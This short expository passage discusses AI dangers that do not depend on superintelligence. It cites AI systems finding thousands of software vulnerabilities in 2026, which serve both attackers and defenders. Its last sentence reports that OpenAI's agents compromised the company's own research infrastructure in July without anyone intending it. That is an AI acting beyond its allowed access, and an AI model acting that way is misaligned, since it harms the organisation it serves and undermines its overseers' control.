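Other dangers don't depend on superintelligence, so they would remain even if fine-tuning could never lead to it. According to Williams, AI systems found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software in 2026. Attackers can use such findings to break in, though defenders can also use them to repair the software. AI systems can also do harm that nobody intended, as when OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure in July.
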